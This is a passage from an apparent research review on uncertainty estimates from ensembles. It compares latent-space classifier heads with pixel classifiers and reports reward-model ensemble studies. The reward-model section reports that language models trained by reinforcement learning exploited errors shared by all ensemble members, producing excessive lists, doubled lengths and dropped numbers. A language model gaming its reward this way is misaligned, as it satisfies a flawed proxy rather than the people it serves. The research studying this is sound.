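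Whether the outputs of classifier heads reveal a hole in the latent space, meaning a region without training codes, depends on which classes surround it. Suppose each code is a single number z, with class B between −4 and −2, and class A between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 8. Two heads have learned logit gaps (A minus B) of 5(z + 0.4) and 5(z − 0.4), which classify all these codes correctly. At z = 0, in the hole between the two classes, the heads disagree, with one giving A a probability of about 88% and the other about 12%. At z = 5, in the hole within class A, both give A a probability of almost 100%, so their outputs don't reveal that the training data had no codes there.

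| Code | Location | Probabilities of A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Among the codes of A | above 99.99%, above 99.99% | 0 |
| 0 | Hole between A and B | 88%, 12% | 0.47 |
| 5 | Hole inside A | above 99.99%, above 99.99% | 0 |

The heads disagree in the hole at 0 because their boundaries fall in slightly different places. They should agree in the hole at 5, because the codes on both sides belong to A. An estimate of the density of the training codes could flag both holes.

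### Pixels and codes compared directly

There seem to be few controlled comparisons of pixel and latent ensembles. The most direct one comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which are images altered just enough to change a classifier's prediction. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, used adversarial training to train 50 classifiers of each kind on MNIST. The latent classifiers were small networks that took 16-number codes from a frozen VAE encoder as input. Each pixel classifier had the same architecture as the encoder and a latent classifier combined, but all its layers were trained on the labels. Both kinds therefore had the same total number of weights, but the latent classifiers had fewer trained on the labels.

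They then moved in a straight line from one digit's code to another's, and decoded each intermediate code for the pixel classifiers. The pixel classifiers' probabilities stayed close to 0 or 1 for most of the path and jumped steeply in between, sometimes with several peaks. The latent classifiers' probabilities changed smoothly, with intermediate values while the digit was ambiguous. The latent classifiers also differed visibly from one another along the path.

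Theobald and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In pixel space, the images of each class form a separate cluster, and a classifier can put a steep boundary anywhere in the wide gap between clusters. A VAE devotes most of its latent space to realistic images and compresses the gap into a thin layer. A pixel classifier's jump is therefore even steeper in latent space, and averaging 50 pixel classifiers smooths only a narrow strip. A classifier head trained on the 16-number latent code is less flexible and learns a more gradual boundary.

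The search for counterfactuals fits this account. Theobald and colleagues started with an image of a 5 and adjusted its VAE code until a pixel classifier assigned the decoded image at least a 99% probability of being a 1. One result was a symbol that didn't look like any digit. Using 50 pixel classifiers improved such images only marginally, if at all. Using an ensemble of latent classifiers produced a much more convincing 1.

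Maps of epistemic uncertainty over a two-dimensional latent space also showed that the pixel ensemble was overconfident well beyond the test digits, while the latent ensemble was more cautious. This result bears most directly on unfamiliar inputs, but it is weak evidence because the maps use different uncertainty scales and were compared by eye, without an AUROC. Every point on the maps is also a code that a VAE trained on digits can decode, so the test leaves out images of shoes and house numbers that the encoder might place among the digits.

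The latent classifiers were more cautious but also less accurate, averaging 96% on test digits compared with about 99% for the pixel classifiers. The conference version of *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) puts the latent figure at 98%. A loss like this would be expected if the code omits some information about the label, though the heads' small size could also explain it.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) used both approaches as baselines for their own method in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*. The task was to change whether CelebA faces appear to smile. Both baselines always changed the prediction, so the table compares the resulting images.

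| Dataset | Measure | Latent ensemble | Pixel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Difference from real images (FID; lower is better) | 105 | 443 |
| CelebA | Visible change from the original (LPIPS; lower is better) | 0.244 | 0.952 |
| CelebA | Log-density of the new code (higher is better) | −2,210 | −1,909 |
| MNIST | Log-density of the new code (higher is better) | −134.1 | −135.7 |

The latent ensemble made far better faces than the single pixel classifier, even though their codes scored as less plausible under a density model. On digits, the two performed almost equally well. Because only the latent system was an ensemble, the comparison can't separate the effect of the codes from that of the ensemble. It also doesn't measure uncertainty.

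Neither study ran a proper test, which would give the same unfamiliar images to pixel and latent ensembles with equal numbers of members, use several encoders for the latent ensemble, and report AUROC alongside the errors at a fixed threshold.

### Different heads or different encoders?

Reward models provide better evidence on shared encoders. They score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁))). Developers then use the scores to pick answers or to train the language model to give better ones, which pushes it towards answers unlike those in the comparison data.

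Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the starting weights and which part of the pretraining text a model read. They fine-tuned each model with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On familiar data, the 25 were about equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

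The reward models diverged on inputs far from their training data, and pretraining mattered most. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining scored each other's top-ranked answers too high, even at larger sizes.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used their average scores to choose among candidate summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

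| Scores from | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining more than doubled the gain over a single model, from 2.0 to 4.7 points. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it might share their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons also preferred the summaries chosen with varied pretraining. On a dialogue task, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when they were used to pick the best of 32 answers. There was also little difference when models were trained by reinforcement learning to write factual summaries.

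Fine-tuning changed the pretrained weights in these experiments, so ensemble members with the same pretraining shared only a starting point. Classifier heads trained on a frozen encoder share the whole encoder, so they would probably disagree even less.

Penalising disagreement among the five scores, by subtracting their standard deviation from their mean, usually did no better than using the mean alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out individual errors, not from using disagreement as a warning.

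Even when the members of an ensemble were pretrained differently, they all shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with a pretraining ensemble on the dialogue task, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, both with the ensemble and with each member alone. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The low spread among the models' scores did not reveal these errors, as with the blazar that six astronomical networks misclassified.

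Later work has not settled whether varied heads help. Gillis and Trappenberg say that how much joint training on one encoder makes the heads alike is an open question. In their survey, they rate such ensembles low to medium at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they inferred this from the design because direct tests were lacking. A 2024 proposal adds a training term to make the heads' predictions differ more. This could make the heads disagree in the holes between codes, but they still couldn't distinguish images that share a code.

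Sharing most of the weights doesn't always suppress disagreement. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (2024) describes an ensemble of five image generators that share everything except the layer that encodes the requested class, which starts from different random weights in each. Each member needs 512,000 trained parameters instead of 456 million. As generation continues past the point where the members branch off, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty rises to ln 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five members, which shows that their outputs had become fully distinct. But a generator can draw the same kind of dog in many ways, so distinct outputs needn't mean that any member lacks knowledge.

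Networks trained independently can still make nearly the same predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks for data made of linked nodes. The ensemble members agreed closely even under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the log-likelihood there by less than 3%. In Kirsch's experiments, wide networks also disagreed less than narrow ones, though they shared no weights. Giving each member its own encoder removes one cause of false agreement, but members can still learn nearly the same function.

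### Spread over latent features

Measuring how much the codes vary between models, instead of comparing the models' predictions, does not capture total uncertainty, according to Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment. Suppose someone trains a dozen models, uses pictures of dogs to find the direction in each model's features that stands for "dog", normalises those directions and computes how much they vary. The result describes how differently the models represent dogs according to one method of finding the direction. It does not include each model's internal uncertainty about dogs or any doubt about whether the method found the right feature.

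Steiner uses a coin that lands heads 51% of the time to illustrate the uncertainty that the spread between models misses. If each model only has to bet on the outcome, they all bet on heads, so the spread is zero even though the coin is nearly fair. Classifier heads that report only their chosen class would have the same problem with an ambiguous digit.

A large spread between encoders' codes can also be misleading, because two encoders might store identical information in a different order. One might give an image the code (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). These codes are far apart, yet heads trained on each could make the same predictions for every image. Reward models have a similar ambiguity. Adding a constant to all the scores for one question doesn't change which answers are preferred, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to train the scores towards a common zero before they could sensibly take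 a median or minimum across models.
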